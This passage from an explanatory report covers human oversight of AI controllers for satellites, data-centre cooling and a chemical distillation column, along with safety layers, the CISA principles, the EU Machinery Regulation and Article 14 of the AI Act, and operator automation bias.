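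Japan could also look for fault in what people did. France's operator might have skipped tests, chosen a careless limit, ignored a warning or failed to publish the satellite's path. Proving any of these would not require explaining the neural network. Runtime assurance would also help, because it records the limit, the measurements and when the backup took over. But without an agreed standard, the two countries could still dispute whether the operator was at fault, even with a clear record.

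Li proposes standards of care designed for AI systems, and would widen the definition of a launching State to include others with a role in the mission. Li also wants to reconsider the rule that a launching State always pays for damage on the ground, arguing that it may be unfair if the State had no control over the AI's decision. This last proposal is less convincing, because people on the ground have even less control and the present rule spares them from having to investigate the software. The working group thinks the existing definitions still let victims identify a country to claim from, although it agrees that AI makes questions of fault more complicated.

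The convention also doesn't cover damage that a launching State causes to its own nationals, a gap that has little to do with how the software works. Several countries may count as launching States for one satellite. If Japan had hosted the French satellite's launch, it would be a launching State too, and Li warns that the convention might then provide no remedy.

### Whether supervision requires a person who can intervene

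Article VI requires the State to supervise and doesn't mention a person who can stop each manoeuvre. Jurisdiction and control under Article VIII are legal powers over the satellite, and don't require an official to be able to steer it. A country can supervise a company by licensing it, setting conditions, demanding records and ordering changes. On this reading, the FCC can supervise Starlink even though nobody at the agency sees a manoeuvre before it happens.

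The working group wants human operators to keep supervisory control, particularly in high-risk missions, but says communication delays make real-time intervention impractical. Both points are about military uses of AI, where the laws of war raise further questions, so they don't settle what Article VI requires of a civilian satellite. Li is more doubtful that a State can supervise AI effectively, because the State may no longer be able to influence what the system decides.

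The safest reading of the treaty is that a satellite may manoeuvre without human approval as long as someone keeps track of how it behaves. Supervision would hardly be "continuing" if a State licensed a satellite and never looked at its record again. The State needs to know how often the system acts and fails, and needs the power to make the operator change a limit or stop using the software.

Countries differ in how much they ask satellite operators to report. SpaceX reports its manoeuvres and failures every six months because it committed to doing so, and the FCC recorded that commitment in the company's licence. Few other operators have to publish similar figures, so nobody can say whether 22 failures in half a year is a good result.

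## AI control of industrial plants and machines

Factories, chemical plants and data centres usually have operators on site or on call, so a person can take over if an AI controller fails. Nobody can travel to a rover or a satellite to do this. Whether an operator can take over in time depends on the plant's design and on how much practice the operator has had.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, which pumps, fans and chillers have to remove. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built an AI system that recommended settings for this equipment. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. By August 2018, a new version was controlling the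 cooling directly in several data centres. It worked in a cycle:

1. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud.
2. The networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect temperatures and energy use.
3. The system discarded options that it had low confidence in or that broke the operators' safety limits. From the rest, it chose the one that would use the least energy.
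4. The data centre's own control system checked the chosen settings against a second set of limits before applying them.

The second check matters when people on site have information that the cloud system lacks. Suppose they take a chiller out of service and lower the maximum water temperature from 15 °C to 12 °C in the local system. If the AI still works from the old limit and proposes 14 °C, the local system rejects that setting.

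A five-minute cycle means 288 decisions a day, far too many for an operator to approve carefully. People instead set the limits beforehand, and during operation they only had to decide whether to leave AI mode, which they could do at any time. The cooling then returned smoothly to the fixed rules that data centres ordinarily use. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Stopping the cooling would have been unsafe because the servers would have kept producing heat. The arrangement resembles runtime assurance on a satellite.

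At launch, the AI made cooling 12% more energy-efficient than it had been in the past, and nine months later about 30% more. Google had kept the AI within narrow limits, giving up some savings for safety. Because the comparison is with past performance, other changes to the equipment could account for part of the gain. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the checks rejected a setting or an operator took over, which would be more informative about the oversight than the energy savings are.

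There is little public information from later years. In January, Data Centre Magazine (2026) still called Google's work the industry's most visible use of machine learning, but the 40% saving it quoted was for the system that Google began using in 2016.

### Thirty-five days at a chemical plant

In early 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a learned controller operate two valves on one distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yokogawa (2022) described this more broadly as AI autonomously controlling a chemical plant. The column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling them, produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber.

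Those two valves were hard to automate. A conventional controller adjusts a valve to bring a measured value to its target. Here the controller had to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could suddenly upset the balance. Experienced operators had therefore set the valves by hand.

The companies introduced the AI in stages. It first learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator that Yokogawa built from the plant's design. Engineers then checked how it would have behaved on past data, including data from times when something had gone wrong. Next it ran on live data and proposed valve settings, and operators themselves entered the ones they approved. The AI controlled the valves directly only after this stage. The plant kept its emergency shutdown equipment and its interlocks, which prevent a machine from starting until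 certain conditions hold. The companies also planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

The AI ran the valves for 840 hours with almost no human intervention, and the product was good enough to sell. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control. The plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the AI in March 2023.

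Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during maintenance, but its later customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, says that a new version was in use after the shutdown. If the engineers had to revise the model, the trial is weaker evidence that a learned controller can tolerate changes to a plant.

According to the customer story, the AI is now a routine part of operations and keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target. Staff are working on a version that would keep it within about 2%, and they hope to use AI in the harder process that turns butadiene into rubber. Yokogawa has sold the technology to other plants since February 2023.

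Industry also uses AI for purposes other than this kind of direct control. A US-led guidance document from December 2025 gives examples from each level of a plant's computer systems. Most of these examples are machine-learning models that detect early signs of a fault, predict when equipment will need maintenance or advise operators. Companies mostly use large language models in their business offices, on data exported from the plant.

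### Layers of protection

Neither installation relied on the AI to keep people safe. Hazardous plants have several layers of protection, each meant to work when the one before it fails.

| Layer | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | Keeps temperature, pressure and level near their targets | Software, which may include a learned controller |
| Alarm | Warns that a value is drifting too far | An operator who responds correctly |
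| Safety system | Shuts the process down at a fixed limit | Its own sensors, logic and valves |
| Physical protection | Releases pressure or contains a spill | Relief valves and walls, with no software |

Suppose a tank normally runs at 80 °C, and its contents react uncontrollably once they reach 120 °C. A learned controller saves energy by reducing the flow of cooling water, and one night it reduces the flow too far. An alarm sounds at 90 °C. The operator needs 8 minutes to notice it, find the cause and open a second cooling valve. At 110 °C, the safety system cuts off the heating and floods the tank's outer jacket with cold water, which takes a minute to work. How much time there is depends on how fast the tank warms up:

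| Warming per minute | Alarm sounds | Operator stops the rise | Safety system stops the rise | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 5 min | 13 min | 16 min | 20 min |
| 6 °C | 1 min 40 s | 9 min 40 s | 6 min | 6 min 40 s |
| 12 °C | 50 s | 8 min 50 s | 3 min 30 s | 3 min 20 s |

In the slow case, the operator stops the rise at 106 °C and the plant keeps running. At 6 °C a minute, the operator would be three minutes too late, but the safety system acts in time. At 12 °C a minute, even the safety system is too slow.

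Engineers could lower the shutdown limit to 100 °C, which would stop the fastest rise after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. In the slow case, however, the safety system would shut the plant down after 10 minutes, while the operator was still making a repair that would have worked. An earlier automatic shutdown protects against faster failures but leaves people less time to fix the problem themselves.

The safety system doesn't need to know why the tank is hot, and the controller can't overrule it. Its value depends on this independence. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once every ten years, the operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of an accident is

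$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or about one accident in 10,000 years. Now suppose all three rely on the same thermometer, and a faulty reading from it causes half of the controller's errors. In those cases the alarm stays silent and the safety system does nothing, so there is an accident about every 20 years.

The controller also needs to be reliable, even with a good safety system. If a learned controller made a dangerous error every month, the same independent operator and safety system would allow an accident about once every 83 years.

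### Whether AI belongs in the safety layer

Engineers can exhaustively test a rule such as "at 110 °C, cut off the heating". They can't do this with a neural network, whose mistakes may also be hard to explain. A learned safety system might share blind spots with a learned controller, especially if both were trained in the same simulator, and the two would then fail together, as with the faulty thermometer.

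The strongest official statement against AI control of industrial plants and machines comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers that run physical processes. The document warns that large language models can invent plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It adds that AI systems in general may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure.

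The EU's new rules for machinery allow a category of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. An outside body must assess each such component, so the manufacturer can't certify it alone, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

There is a reasonable case for allowing such components. A fixed rule works well for a temperature, but it can't recognise a worker half hidden behind a pallet. A neural network connected to a camera may be able to. A cautious design would let the network trigger extra stops but never cancel a stop triggered by the conventional safety system. The network's mistakes would then cause needless shutdowns without removing any existing protection. This works less well where a shutdown is itself dangerous.

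### The CISA principles

CISA wrote the principles with eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They are voluntary and meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. Under the principles, owners should understand AI's risks, consider whether they need it at all, define clear responsibilities, set up testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

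CISA says that people remain responsible for safety, and it distinguishes AI that gives advice from AI that acts. Advice can go through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. AI that directly influences control calls for more caution, because a problem can get worse before operators notice it. Owners should therefore limit how much AI controls without a human in the loop. They can also require a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a value crosses a threshold or two sensors give conflicting readings.

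The controllers at Google and Yokkaichi both act without approval, so they sit uneasily with this advice, although "limit" is weaker than "forbid". They fit the advice on fail-safes much better:

- Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the plant switches back.
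- Safety procedures should cover the new ways in which the AI can fail, and explain how to bypass or replace it.
- Logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a permanent way in. This suits an AI that predicts when a pump will wear out. A controller in the cloud, like Google's, has to send instructions back, which gives attackers a route to the equipment.

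Another recommendation is to compare how often an AI system raises false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an AI detector catches 95% of faults but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 1,000 hours, it will raise about ten false alarms and one real one. An operator who has dismissed ten false alarms may well dismiss the real one too, so a detector that sounds accurate can make alarms a weaker safeguard.

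The principles are sensible, and several match what the two installations had already done. But they include no numerical limits, and CISA reports no evidence on whether plants that follow them have fewer accidents.

### The EU's rules for machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Shops and dealers can keep selling machines that were lawfully on the market before that date. The regulation covers equipment with moving parts, such as robots, presses and driverless loaders, and excludes road vehicles, aircraft and machinery specially designed for temporary use in research laboratories.

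For a machine with self-evolving behaviour that works with some degree of autonomy, the control system must meet three requirements:

- It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

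The law also limits the machine's autonomy. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, and neither the machine nor its operator may change a setting or rule if this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

However, the regulation's definitions don't explain "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. Many industrial systems instead use a controller that learned in a simulator and no longer changes, and it is less clear whether the term covers them.

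Autonomous mobile machines have separate rules. A driverless loader in a quarry, for example, must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, animals and obstacles near it, and some machines need both. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person elsewhere. The loader can't operate if this function is off. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly and can only stop the loader, start it or move it to a safe position. The loader must perform its safety functions by itself, so the safety of a worker who steps in front of it doesn't depend on how quickly the supervisor reacts.

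The supervisor may use these powers only while able to see the loader and its working area, directly or by camera. This is a good rule for starting a machine, but read literally it would also prevent a supervisor from stopping a loader whose camera had failed, which looks like a drafting mistake. The loader's own protective devices and emergency stop would have to cover that case.

The regulation treats human intervention as a last line of defence, requiring emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Designers must also avoid monitoring tasks that require long concentration and, where relevant, make self-evolving machines communicate what they are about to do and why.

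### Article 14 after the 2026 amendments

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
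- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

This list closely matches the information, understanding and authority that an overseer needs. It omits time, although the oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy. A stop button would satisfy the last item on the list but wouldn't help the operator of a tank that warms by 6 °C a minute.

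In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* delayed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also changed how the requirements apply to machinery.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 for uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components in water, gas and electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
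| Article 14 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 for AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | No longer applies directly |
| New AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation | None | By 2 August 2028 |

The machinery change is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those for high-risk AI, including human oversight, and give a consistent level of protection. Until those requirements apply, a new machine will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour and supervision, but not Article 14 of the AI Act. Other high-risk systems on the market before their new compliance date are mostly exempt from the AI Act's requirements unless their design changes significantly.

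The amendments also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether many industrial systems count as high-risk. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance, with no effect on safety, no longer qualifies. But a system does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety.

A controller like the one at Yokkaichi would be hard to classify in Europe. Its purpose is to save steam and keep the product pure, which sounds like optimisation. If it failed, the column might overheat, but a separate safety system would shut the column down. The definition doesn't specify whether to count that protection when judging the danger. If regulators do count it, a plant with good safety layers could run a learned controller outside Article 14. That would be defensible as long as somebody checks that the layers are independent.

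### Operators who rarely act

Alarms, manual fallback and Article 14 all rely on the operator being able to take over. CISA accepts Bainbridge's objection that operators lose this ability when they rarely use it.

During the 35 days, operators in the Yokkaichi control room phoned a member of staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators were paying attention, but they weren't sure whether the AI was making a mistake or whether they had the authority to stop it. Phoning for permission also adds minutes to the response time.

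That unease later disappeared. In Yokogawa's customer story, staff say they are now comfortable with the AI and rate it 100% reliable. No controller is that reliable, and this level of trust is what the AI Act means by automation bias. The evidence is a few interviews that Yokogawa published to promote its product, so it can't show how common the change is. Yokogawa also doesn't describe a test in which operators took over without warning after months of AI control. Such a test would provide the most direct evidence on Bainbridge's objection.

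The two installations also differ in what takes over when the AI is off. When Google's operators leave AI mode, fixed rules control the cooling. Staff at Yokkaichi say they can return to the normal control system, but that system could never operate the two valves automatically, so a person would have to set them by hand again. The company has said that experienced staff are retiring, and their successors will have had little reason to learn the skill. The plant's separate safety equipment should still prevent an accident, so the first losses would probably be wasted steam and poor product.

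Bainbridge's remedy, a short period of manual control in every shift, would give up little of the steam saved by AI control. If manual control uses 100 units of steam an hour and the AI uses 60, one hour of manual operation in every 12-hour shift would raise the average to about 63, so the plant would save about 37% instead of 40%. CISA recommends that staff keep up their operating skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the vibration of a machine.

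The law does less to secure this. Article 14 requires a system to help people stay aware of automation bias, but being aware of the bias doesn't give them practice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the plant's managers decide how many alarms each operator handles and whether anyone still runs the column by hand. The July 2026 amendments also softened the general duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.
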